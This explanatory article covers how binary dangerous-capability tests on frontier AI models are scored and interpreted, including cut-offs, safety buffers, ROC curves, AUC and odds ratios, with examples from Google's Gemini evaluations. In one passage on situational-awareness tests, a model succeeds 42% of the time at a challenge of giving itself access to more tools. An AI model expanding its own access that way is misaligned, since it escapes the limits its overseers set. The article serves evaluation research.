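# How much a yes-or-no dangerous-capability test tells us when positive cases are rare

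## Yes-or-no tests for dangerous capabilities and their four outcomes

A dangerous-capability test is a set of tasks meant to show whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause, or help someone cause, a specified severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, run such tests before they release a new model, and government institutes run their own. The tasks are usually substitutes for the harmful activity itself. Testers can't let an amateur build a pathogen with a chatbot's help, for example, so they may instead check whether the chatbot can answer exam questions about the laboratory steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists four formats: multiple-choice questions, practical tasks that the model attempts with software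 tools, open questions whose answers a person marks, and trials that measure how far people get with a difficult task when the model helps them.

Every test format produces a score, or several scores and an expert's opinion of them. Under its safety policy, the company then reduces these results to a yes or no on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of real ability at which a model counts as dangerous. Shah and colleagues place this threshold where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools.

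### Why a score becomes a yes or a no

Ability comes in degrees, and Shah and colleagues would prefer tests that register gradual improvement to tests that give only a pass or fail. But companies use the results to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model or add safeguards. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start from this need for clear-cut choices in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a guide to test design drawn from cybersecurity. They also want experts to agree on the threshold while the test is being designed, because a dispute about it does far more damage once the results are in.

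Other industries often set thresholds on risk itself. In United States aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this approach more principled, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to support a release decision. They recommend that companies base the decision mainly on capabilities and use risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

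Companies have largely taken the same approach. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve company policies. Most of them describe levels of ability that would call for strong new safeguards, and eight include conditions for halting development.

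A no supports release. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model has reached none of the listed levels. Shah and colleagues call the supporting argument an inability safety case: the system is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm. A yes starts a longer process, but the model can still be released. Before Google offers the public a model that has crossed a threshold for misuse, it has to judge that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough against theft. This process partly depends on judgement. For example, Google may count it in a model's favour that competitors already offer something equally capable with few safeguards.

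### The capability threshold and the cut-off

Testers use a model's score to judge whether it has crossed a capability threshold, because they don't observe the crossing directly. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, which is the lowest score that counts as a yes. Testers flag a model that reaches the cut-off and clear a model that scores below it.

People set both the level of capability that counts as dangerous and the cut-off score for flagging a model, so the two are easy to confuse. Once a policy has defined the dangerous level, whether a particular model is above it is a fact about the model. Moving the cut-off score changes how many models testers flag, but not how dangerous any of them are.

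Developers often set the cut-off short of the threshold because they cannot test constantly, and a model might cross the threshold between rounds of tests. Shah and colleagues describe the usual precaution, in which the developer picks a safety buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The developer then looks for a pass condition, which is a result on a set of evaluations that indicates the model is one buffer away from the threshold. A pass is therefore a warning, since it means the model has done well at something dangerous.

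Google applied a rule of this kind to Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company sets "alert thresholds" significantly below its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google expects no model to reach the critical level before the next regular test.

Machine-learning research shows the difference between the two lines most clearly. The critical level there is the ability to automate the whole process of AI research and development at a competitive cost. The alert is an average score on RE-Bench, a set of engineering problems that each take a human expert several hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, but the model did not reach the alert. Google had set the alert above human performance because AI systems should find it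 especially easy to match people on short problems that need little context. So a cut-off that looks high on the test's scale may still be well below the critical level.

In cybersecurity, the model did reach the alert threshold for helping with high-impact attacks and cutting their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google still judged that the model fell short of the critical level, because it struggled with many of the hardest challenges. Google responded to the alert by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

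The width of the buffer is unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind gives no quantified confidence level or safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) caution in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the early signs of a dangerous ability may appear only shortly before the ability itself, or at the same time. A cautious cut-off would then give little or no extra time.

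### The two-by-two table

If we knew which models were dangerous, we could sort every test result into one of four outcomes, based on whether the model is dangerous and whether the test flagged it. The table counts these outcomes for a hypothetical example in which test A is run on 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous.

| Result of test A | Dangerous (at or above the capability threshold) | Not dangerous (below it) | Total |
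|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score at or above the cut-off) | 9 hits (true positives) | 99 false alarms (false positives) | 108 |
| Cleared (score below the cut-off) | 1 miss (false negative) | 891 correct clearances (true negatives) | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A miss is the error that safety policies exist to prevent, because it leads a company to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Misses can happen when testers fail to draw out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on a project called Naptime then built better supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Anyone who had cleared the model because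 of the 5% score would have mistaken a limit of the testers' methods for a limit of the model.

A model can complete a test task without having the dangerous capability, which makes the result a false alarm. Barnett and Thiergart treat a success as conclusive evidence that the model can do the task, but the capability threshold concerns harm in the world, and the task is only a proxy for that. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may pass a test of finding software flaws because the same flaw was in its training data, which says little about whether it could find a new one. False alarms lead to needless restrictions, and Gekker and colleagues warn that they also erode trust in the test before a real danger turns up. A safety buffer produces some false alarms by design, because it triggers an alert before a model reaches the critical level. If Google was right that Gemini 2.5 Pro had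 not reached that level, its cyber alert was a false alarm of this kind.

Four quantities come straight out of the table:

- Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of dangerous models that the test flags: hits / (hits + misses) = 9/10 = 0.90.
- The false-positive rate is the share of models below the capability threshold that the test flags: false alarms / (false alarms + correct clearances) = 99/990 = 0.10.
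- Specificity is the share of those same models that the test clears: 891/990 = 0.90, which is one minus the false-positive rate.
- The base rate is the share of dangerous models among all those tested: 10/1,000 = 0.01.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe the test, and each is calculated from a single column. The base rate describes the population being tested, so calculating it requires the totals of both columns. The thousand frontier models are hypothetical. For a single new model, the base rate is the probability one would assign to its being dangerous before seeing the test result, and imagining a thousand models lets us express that probability in whole numbers.

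Describing the test requires two rates because the overall share of correct verdicts is nearly useless when dangerous models are rare. Test A gives the correct verdict on 900 of 1,000 models. A tester who cleared every model without looking would be correct on 990 but would miss all ten dangerous ones.

The sensitivity of 0.90 is an average over whichever dangerous models the testers had. Models barely over the capability threshold will tend to score lower than models far beyond it, so the same test could have a sensitivity well under 0.90 on a batch of borderline cases. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical treatment of these tests, instead treats "test sensitivity" as a function that gives the detection rate at each level of danger.

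### Three kinds of rarity

The base rate here is the share of models that have the dangerous capability. It is easy to confuse with the share of one model's trials that succeed or the share of its users' requests that are harmful, which are also low in AI safety work.

Testers commonly let a model attempt the same task many times, and it may succeed only occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each of eleven challenges in situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its own setting. It never succeeded at eight of them, and its highest success rate was 42%, on a challenge that required it to give itself access to more tools. In the cybersecurity tests, Google allowed between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

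If a single success counts as a positive result, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, this is 18% with 10 attempts and 64% with 50. Such a model therefore has a 36% chance of failing all 50 attempts, yet it may still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying.

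Once a model is on the market, harmful requests are the rare cases. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring systems that try to catch users seeking a dangerous capability, for instance with classifiers, programs that give each exchange a probability of harm. Each request is a separate case, and the model's own ability is no longer in question. If a classifier with test A's error rates screened a million requests, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 90 and raise 99,990 false alarms. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, but the developer is in a much better position because it can collect and label thousands of requests until it knows the classifier's error rates well, which nobody can do with dangerous models.

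From here on, we focus mainly on how rare dangerous models are, because this strongly affects how much a verdict tells us about a new model. Dangerous behaviour can also be rare within one model's trials, which matters when interpreting a clean run, a series of trials in which the model never produced the behaviour.

### Why the record holds so few dangerous models

Few frontier models exist, because a small number of companies build them and each produces only a handful a year.

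The policies make positive cases even rarer, because they are meant to trigger action before or at the first crossing. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework with a promise to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safety and security measures before models reach those levels, as part of ordinary development. A policy that works as intended will therefore produce a long series of noes and then perhaps one yes, after which the company shifts from testing for the ability to containing it. For example, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in four areas of risk and concluded that it had reached no critical level in any of them.

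Developers have since become less sure of their negative results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) contains separate assessments for weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the release, thezvi observes that the summarized results do not rule out that the model has crossed various thresholds. That is weaker than a confirmed crossing, and it leaves open which column of the table the model belongs in.

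## The ROC curve and what one yes-or-no result shows on it

A test's sensitivity and false-positive rate both depend on where the testers put the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the others. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with a point for every possible cut-off, the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Radar engineers developed the method during the Second World War, hence the name. It is now common in medicine, weather forecasting and machine learning. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, counted nearly 8,000 papers that used it in 2017.

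### Building the curve from twelve scores

Suppose testers have run a test on twelve models and somehow know that four are dangerous and eight are harmless, meaning below the capability threshold. The scores, out of 100, are:

- Dangerous: 92, 81, 67, 48
- Harmless: 74, 59, 55, 41, 36, 30, 22, 15

We start with a cut-off above 92, so the test flags nothing. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both zero, so the curve starts in the bottom-left corner. Then we lower the cut-off past one score at a time. When it drops below a dangerous model's score, sensitivity rises by 1/4 and the curve goes straight up. When it drops below a harmless model's score, the false-positive rate rises by 1/8 and the curve goes to the right.

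| Cut-off | Newly flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 92 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 92 | dangerous | 0.25 | 0 |
| 81 | dangerous | 0.50 | 0 |
| 74 | harmless | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 67 | dangerous | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 59 | harmless | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 55 | harmless | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 48 | dangerous | 1 | 0.375 |
| 41 | harmless | 1 | 0.50 |
| 15 | the last four harmless models | 1 | 1 |

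The diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner is the curve of a worthless test. A tester who ignored the scores and flagged 30% of models at random would flag about 30% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones, which gives a point on the diagonal. A useful test's curve lies above the diagonal because the test flags a larger share of the dangerous models than of the harmless ones. A perfect test's curve runs up the left edge to the top-left corner and then straight across the top.

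The slope of the curve at any score is that score's likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as common the score is among dangerous models as among harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off slightly past that score moves the curve up by the share of dangerous models with about that score and right by the share of harmless models with about that score. The slope is the first share divided by the second.

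With only twelve models, each step of the curve is vertical or horizontal, so we have to group the scores to see this. Three of the four dangerous models and one of the eight harmless ones scored 60 or more, which gives a slope of 0.75/0.125 = 6. One dangerous model and two harmless ones scored between 45 and 59. The slope there is 0.25/0.25 = 1, so a score in this range doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous. Only harmless models scored below 45, so the slope there is 0.

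These slopes fall from left to right, so the grouped curve is concave. Gneiting and Vogel proved that a curve is concave exactly when the probability that a model is dangerous never falls as its score rises. Without that property, flagging every model above a single cut-off makes little sense. Curves from small samples usually have dents, like the one here where the harmless model at 74 ranks above the dangerous one at 67. A dent that persisted in a large sample would mean that some high scores were weaker evidence of danger than some lower ones.

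### The area under the curve

The area under the curve (AUC) reduces the whole plot to one number. Each harmless model contributes a column of width 1/8, because the curve moves right by that much when the cut-off drops past its score. The column's height is the share of dangerous models that outscore the harmless one, because the cut-off has passed their scores by then. For example, two of the four dangerous models outscore the harmless model at 74, so its column has an area of 1/8 × 2/4 = 2/32.

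There are 4 × 8 = 32 ways to pair a dangerous model with a harmless one, and two of those pairs consist of the model at 74 and a dangerous model that beats it. Adding up the columns therefore counts the pairs in which the dangerous model scores higher:

AUC = (2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/32 = 28/32 = 0.875

If we drew one dangerous and one harmless model at random, the dangerous one would score higher 87.5% of the time. Gneiting and Walz (2021) explain in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* that a tied pair counts as half, as if a coin toss had settled it. The AUC is 0.5 for a worthless test and 1 for a perfect one. Gneiting and Vogel suggest calling values between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong" and values between 0.65 and 0.75 "moderate".

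### When the developer reports only a yes or a no

Suppose the developer uses a cut-off of 60 and publishes only the verdicts. The test flags three of the four dangerous models and one of the eight harmless ones. Readers can plot the point with sensitivity 0.75 and false-positive rate 0.125, but they can't recover the rest of the curve. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) argues that such a result should be shown as a single point. Researchers often draw a curve anyway, using straight lines to join the point to the bottom-left corner, where the test would flag nothing, and to the top-right corner, where it would flag everything.

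The area under these two lines is (sensitivity + specificity)/2, and we can derive it from the pairs. The verdicts put a pair in the right order if the test flags the dangerous model and clears the harmless one, which has probability sensitivity × specificity. They put it in the wrong order if the test does the opposite. In every other pair both models get the same verdict, which makes a tie. Counting each tie as half gives:

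sensitivity × specificity + ½ [sensitivity × (1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity) × specificity] = (sensitivity + specificity)/2

The result depends heavily on how we treat the ties, because a yes-or-no test produces so many of them. If we count ties as failures, the area is just sensitivity × specificity, which corresponds to joining the points with steps instead of straight lines. We could also count every tie as a success. The three conventions give these areas for tests A, B and C:

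| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Ties count half (straight lines) | Ties count as failures (steps) | Ties count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.744 | 0.494 | 0.994 |
| C | 0.988 | 0.50 | 0.744 | 0.494 | 0.994 |

Test A has a clearly larger area than tests B and C under the usual convention and a slightly smaller one under the most generous convention. Tests B and C have equal areas under all three conventions, although they make opposite kinds of errors. Test B misses half of the dangerous models, while test C misses 12 in 1,000 but flags half of the harmless ones.

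Muschelli found that statistical software doesn't handle ties consistently. In his example, a yes-or-no predictor has an area of 0.604 if ties count as half and 0.364 if they count as zero. Most of the programs he tried, in R, Python and SAS, reported 0.604. One Stata command gives 0.604 and another gives 0.364. The R package fbroc reported 0.604 but by default drew the stepped curve, which has an area of 0.364.

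None of these figures is the AUC of the score behind the verdict. An ROC curve never falls from left to right, so the true curve through test A's point could have any area between 0.81 and 0.99. For tests B and C, the range is 0.494 to 0.994. If we also assume the curve is concave, it can't dip below the straight lines, so the lower limit rises to 0.90 for test A and 0.744 for tests B and C. A smooth curve through the point, such as the one with a constant odds ratio, would give another area.

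The area under the ROC curve for yes-or-no verdicts depends on the cut-off, even when the models and their scores stay the same. The twelve models' full scores give an AUC of 0.875. Verdicts at a cut-off of 60 give an area of (0.75 + 0.875)/2 = 0.8125. At a cut-off of 80, the test flags two dangerous models and no harmless ones, and the area drops to 0.75.

Gneiting and Vogel defend the straight lines because a tester could reach any point on them by randomizing. For example, a developer could run test A on a random half of its models and clear the other half without testing them, which would give a sensitivity of 0.45 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Muschelli replies, in effect, that the line gives a false impression of choice, since the test can only achieve one pair of rates. His view seems to fit safety testing better, because no developer could justify clearing half of its models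 at random. Muschelli accepts straight lines if intermediate scores could exist, prefers steps otherwise, and wants researchers to say how they treated ties. A dangerous-capability test usually has a finer score behind it, and publishing that score would remove the need to guess the curve's shape.

The slopes of the straight lines still give the likelihood ratios. The line from the bottom-left corner to test A's point has a slope of 0.90/0.10 = 9, which is the likelihood ratio of being flagged. The line from that point to the top-right corner has a slope of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, which is the likelihood ratio of being cleared.

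### Why the base rate drops out

ROC analysis is attractive when dangerous models are rare because the curve doesn't depend on the base rate. Each of its two rates comes from a single column of the two-by-two table, so if the testers had 800 harmless models instead of eight, with scores spread in the same proportions, the curve would stay the same. Testers can therefore study a test on a collection with unusually many dangerous models and still learn something about its use where such models are scarce. The curve also depends only on the order of the scores, as Gneiting and Walz note, so testers can rescale the scores without changing it.

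However, the AUC can change if the distribution of scores within either group changes. Suppose developers stop making weak models and the five lowest-scoring harmless ones drop out of our example, leaving three that scored 74, 59 and 55. The dangerous model now has the higher score in only 8 of 12 pairs, so the AUC falls from 0.875 to 0.67 even though the test is the same. A tester could also raise the AUC by adding old, weak models that nobody suspected of being dangerous.

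A more basic complaint comes from medicine. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) contends that the two rates on an ROC curve are not relevant to the choice of treatment. A doctor needs to know how likely a patient with a given result is to be ill, whereas sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe patients whose illness is already known. A developer with a flagged model is in the doctor's position. This is a good reason not to stop at the curve, but the developer still needs both rates, together with the base rate, to work out how likely the flagged model is to be dangerous. (Precision-recall curves bring the base rate into the plot itself.)

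### Hand's objection and the reply

AUC is also the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates, with every rate weighted equally. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) lists this among the standard interpretations of AUC. The average can mislead because it includes false-positive rates that few developers would accept. In the example of twelve models, 0.5 of the total area of 0.875 lies in the right half of the plot, where the test flags at least half of the harmless models.

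The problem is worst when two curves cross, because the test with the larger area may be worse at nearly every cut-off people would use. Hand expects crossings to be common, since people mostly compare tests of similar quality. He cites a 1998 comparison of several classifiers on ten data sets, in which one classifier was best along the whole curve for only one data set. The straight-line curves of tests B and C also cross, and because their areas are equal, comparing the areas does not show how the tests differ.

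Hand's main objection is about how we weigh a miss against a false alarm. That weighting depends on the decision, so it should be the same whichever test we use. If we know how much harm each error does, we can minimise the expected harm by flagging a model when its probability of being dangerous is above the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, we should flag every model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

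If we don't know the costs, we can find the lowest achievable loss for each possible cost ratio and average over the ratios. Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to such an average. If the two costs are scaled to add up to one and the base rate is π, the average loss is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). But the weight on each cost ratio depends on the test's scores, because each cut-off is weighted in proportion to how many models score there.

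To see the effect, suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that we have two tests that sort models into groups:

- The first test puts 90% of models in a group where 1% are dangerous and the rest in a group where 91% are. Its AUC puts nine-tenths of the weight on a miss being 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and one-tenth on a false alarm being about ten times as bad as a miss.
- The second test puts half of the models in a group where 2% are dangerous and half in a group where 18% are. Its AUC puts half of the weight on a miss being 49 times as bad as a false alarm and half on its being about 4.6 times as bad.

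If we compare these AUCs, we judge the two tests by different standards. Hand likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. He proposes replacing AUC with the H measure, which applies the same weights to every test. His default weights favour moderate cost ratios over extreme ones, though he would prefer experts to choose weights that suit the problem. Unlike AUC, the H measure depends on the base rate.

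In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that Hand's result assumes people always pick the best cut-off for their costs. In practice, people may not know the curve, or the best cut-off on one set of cases may be a poor one on the next. Flach and colleagues instead use each tested case's score in turn as the cut-off, whatever the costs. They then average the loss, giving equal weight to every balance between the two kinds of error. This balance reflects both the costs and the sizes of the two groups. The expected loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4. Because the weights no longer depend on the test, a higher AUC means a lower expected loss on the same scale for every test. Flach and colleagues also note that Hand's criticism doesn't affect the interpretation of AUC as the chance of ranking a random pair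 correctly.

The reply succeeds, but the average it defends is odd. Even a test that ranked every pair correctly would have an expected loss of 1/4, because the average includes so many bad cut-offs. Such an average may suit someone who has no idea where the cut-off will be. But a developer with a written alert threshold has already chosen a cut-off, presumably because it considers misses worse than false alarms, and has little use for an average over all the others. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later advised people to compare expected losses under whichever method of choosing cut-offs fits what they know about the conditions of use. In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) defend AUC as a useful measure that shouldn't be the only one.

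### Reporting the useful part of the curve

One remedy is to measure the area only over the false-positive rates that someone might accept. For rates up to 0.05, the straight-line curves give an average sensitivity of about 0.45 for test B, 0.23 for test A and 0.05 for test C. Test B now comes first, although test A had by far the larger total area. These partial areas still depend on the straight lines, since neither test A nor test C has an observed point in that range.

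A simpler option is to report the sensitivity at a stated low false-positive rate, such as 0.01. The testers raise the cut-off until they flag only 1% of the harmless cases, then report what share of the dangerous ones they still catch. They can also plot the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.001 to 0.01 takes up as much room as 0.1 to 1. We already know that test B has a sensitivity of 0.50 at a false-positive rate of 0.012. To find the sensitivity of tests A and C at a rate near 0.01, we would need the underlying scores, which a yes-or-no report leaves out.

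Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires many harmless cases. With eight harmless models, the lowest rate we can observe above zero is 0.125. To observe a rate of 0.01, we need at least a hundred harmless cases, and for 0.001, at least a thousand. Developers can collect that many user requests, but not that many frontier models.

If a safety policy most needs to prevent misses, it may be better to fix the sensitivity at 0.95 or higher than to fix a low false-positive rate. The developer could then report what share of harmless models the test flags at that sensitivity. Of the three invented tests, only test C has an observed point in that range, and there it flags half of the harmless models.

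## The odds ratio and what it leaves out

It is hard to rank two yes-or-no tests when one has the higher sensitivity and the other has the lower false-positive rate. Researchers often get round this by combining the two rates into a single number, the diagnostic odds ratio. It is the odds that a test flags a dangerous model divided by the odds that it flags a harmless one. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

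In the two-by-two table, test A flagged 9 dangerous models and missed 1, so the odds of a flag are 9 for dangerous models. It flagged 99 harmless models and cleared 891, so the odds for harmless models are 99/891, or 1/9. Dividing 9 by 1/9 gives an odds ratio of 81.

By rearranging the terms, we can also write the odds ratio as one likelihood ratio divided by another:

odds ratio = [sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [false-positive rate/(1 − false-positive rate)]

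= [sensitivity/false-positive rate] ÷ [(1 − sensitivity)/(1 − false-positive rate)]

In the last line, we divide the positive likelihood ratio (for being flagged) by the negative likelihood ratio (for being cleared). For test A these are 9 and 1/9, the slopes of the two straight lines in its ROC plot, and dividing them again gives 81. The two ratios match the odds in the previous paragraph only because test A's sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal.

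Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, recommend the odds ratio to doctors who want to compare tests on one scale. It runs from zero to infinity, and a value of 1 means that the test flags dangerous and harmless models at the same rate. A value below 1 means that it flags harmless models at a higher rate than dangerous ones, so reversing its verdicts would improve it.

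The odds ratio rises steeply as sensitivity approaches 1 or the false-positive rate approaches 0. If test A's sensitivity rose from 0.90 to 0.99 and its false-positive rate stayed the same, the odds ratio would rise from 81 to 891. Raising sensitivity further to 0.999 would increase the odds ratio to 8,991, even though the test would catch less than one more model per hundred dangerous ones.

### Why the base rate doesn't change it

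Like the ROC curve, the odds ratio stays the same when the share of dangerous models in the sample changes. To prove this, call the number of hits a, false alarms b, misses c and correct clearances d. The odds ratio is then (a/c)/(b/d), or ad/bc. Now suppose the testers collect k times as many harmless models and the test flags the same share of them. The second column of the table becomes kb and kd, and the odds ratio becomes

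(a × kd)/(kb × c) = ad/bc

The k cancels. For example, if testers ran test A on 500 dangerous and 500 harmless models, they would expect 450 hits, 50 misses, 50 false alarms and 450 correct clearances. The odds ratio is still 450 × 450/(50 × 50) = 81.

Unlike the odds ratio, the overall share of correct verdicts depends on how common positive cases are whenever sensitivity and specificity differ, as Glas and colleagues point out. Test B, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.012, gives the correct verdict on 74% of models if half of them are dangerous and on 98% if only one in a hundred is.

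The proof assumes that the extra models resemble the ones already in their column. Adding old, weak models would raise the odds ratio, as it raises the AUC. Glas and colleagues likewise say that the odds ratio probably depends on how severe the disease is among the patients tested, as every other measure of accuracy does.

### How it differs from a risk ratio

The risk ratio measures how many times as likely a flagged model is to be dangerous as a cleared one. Unlike the odds ratio, it depends on the base rate. In test A's table, 9 of the 108 flagged models are dangerous and 1 of the 892 cleared models is, so the risk ratio is (9/108)/(1/892), or about 74. People often mistake the odds ratio, which is 81 here, for the risk ratio.

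The odds ratio and the risk ratio are close here because dangerous models are rare. When few models in a group are dangerous, dividing their number by the size of the whole group gives nearly the same result as dividing it by the number of harmless models. Test A's risk ratio would be only 9 if half of all models were dangerous, 41 if one in ten were, and about 80 if one in a thousand were.

Danger has to be rare among the flagged models, as well as in the whole population, for the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio. With a base rate of 1%, test B has an odds ratio of 81 but a risk ratio of about 58, because almost three in ten of the models it flags are dangerous.

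A low base rate doesn't bring the odds ratio close to the positive likelihood ratio, which is also easy to confuse with it. Test A has a positive likelihood ratio of 9 and an odds ratio of 81 however rare dangerous models are. The two would be close only if the test flagged a small share of both dangerous and safe models.

### Three tests with an odds ratio of 81

Tests A, B and C all have the same odds ratio, although they make very different errors. To see why, we can write out the odds that each test flags a model. (The exact rates behind the rounded figures 0.012 and 0.988 are 1/82 and 81/82.)

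| Test | Odds of flagging a dangerous model | Odds of flagging a harmless model | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1/9 | 9 | 0.11 | 81 |
| B | 1 | 1/81 | 41 | 0.51 | 81 |
| C | 81 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.024 | 81 |

If we divide both of test A's odds by nine, we get test B's odds, and if we multiply them by nine, we get test C's. The factor of nine cancels when we take the ratio, just as k did when we added harmless models. The odds ratio therefore leaves out how readily the test flags models in general, as well as the base rate.

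How readily a test flags models largely determines what it is good for. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a verdict multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous. A flag from test B multiplies those odds by 41, so the test is good for confirming danger. A clearance from test B only cuts the odds by about half, because the test misses half of all dangerous models. Test C is good for excluding danger, because a clearance divides the odds by 41, while a flag only doubles them.

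A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability would have substantial evidence if test C cleared the model, but only weak evidence if test B did. If a report gave only the odds ratio, readers could not tell whether the evidence was substantial or weak.

The odds ratio does limit how far either verdict can shift the odds of danger. For all three tests, the positive likelihood ratio is 81 times the negative one. A useful test has a negative ratio below 1, so its positive ratio must be below 81. Its positive ratio is also above 1, so its negative ratio must be above 1/81. A developer who needed a clearance to divide the odds of danger by 100 could therefore reject any test with an odds ratio of 81 without knowing its two rates. An odds ratio above 100 wouldn't be enough to accept a test, though, because a positive result might shift the odds a lot and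 a clearance only a little.

Glas and colleagues' own example has the same problem. They compare three kinds of scan for detecting whether ovarian cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen, using data from a study of 280 patients:

| Scan | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 0.69 | 0.93 | 10 | 0.33 | 31 (15–67) |
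| CT | 0.92 | 0.81 | 5.1 | 0.10 | 51 (17–151) |
| MRI | 0.95 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 0.06 | 77 (18–340) |

The paper concludes from the odds ratios that MRI performs best. But a positive ultrasound is about twice as strong evidence as a positive MRI, so ultrasound is better for confirming that the cancer has spread, while MRI is better for ruling it out. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that even the ranking by odds ratio is uncertain.

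### The curve with a constant odds ratio

If a test's odds ratio were 81 at every cut-off, we could draw its whole ROC curve from that one number. Writing f for the false-positive rate, we solve the definition of the odds ratio for sensitivity:

sensitivity = 81f/(1 + 80f)

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.075 | |
| 0.012 | 0.50 | test B |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | test A |
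| 0.20 | 0.953 | |
| 0.50 | 0.988 | test C |

The curve rises steeply from the bottom-left corner, bends near test A's point and flattens towards the top-right corner. It is symmetric about the diagonal from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and tests B and C are mirror images across that diagonal. Test A lies on the diagonal, where sensitivity equals specificity. *Variants of the ROC Curve with Applications to Meta-Analysis* (Fill, 2007) gives the value they share at this point as √OR/(1 + √OR), where OR is the odds ratio. For an odds ratio of 81, that is 9/10.

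All three tests could therefore be the same set of tasks with different cut-offs. A developer could get test B by raising test A's cut-off, and test C by lowering it. The odds ratio would stay at 81, even though the change would matter a great deal to anyone who relied on the verdicts.

To find the area under the curve, we replace 81 with OR and integrate over f from 0 to 1. It helps to split the formula for sensitivity first:

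OR × f/(1 + (OR − 1)f) = [OR/(OR − 1)] × [1 − 1/(1 + (OR − 1)f)]

The integral of 1/(1 + (OR − 1)f) is ln(OR)/(OR − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives

AUC = OR × [(OR − 1) − ln(OR)]/(OR − 1)²

For an odds ratio of 81, the area under the curve is 81 × (80 − 4.394)/6,400 = 0.957. The straight lines through the same tests' points gave areas of 0.90 for test A and 0.744 for tests B and C. The 0.957 figure comes from assuming that the odds ratio is 81 at every cut-off, which a single yes-or-no result can't confirm.

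The assumption holds if dangerous and harmless models' scores both follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, and differ only in their average. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (Sewak and Hothorn, 2022) shows that it also holds if some way of stretching the test's scale, without changing the order of the scores, would give both groups this shape. In the paper's model, the distance between the two averages on the stretched scale is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, or about 4.4 for an odds ratio of 81.

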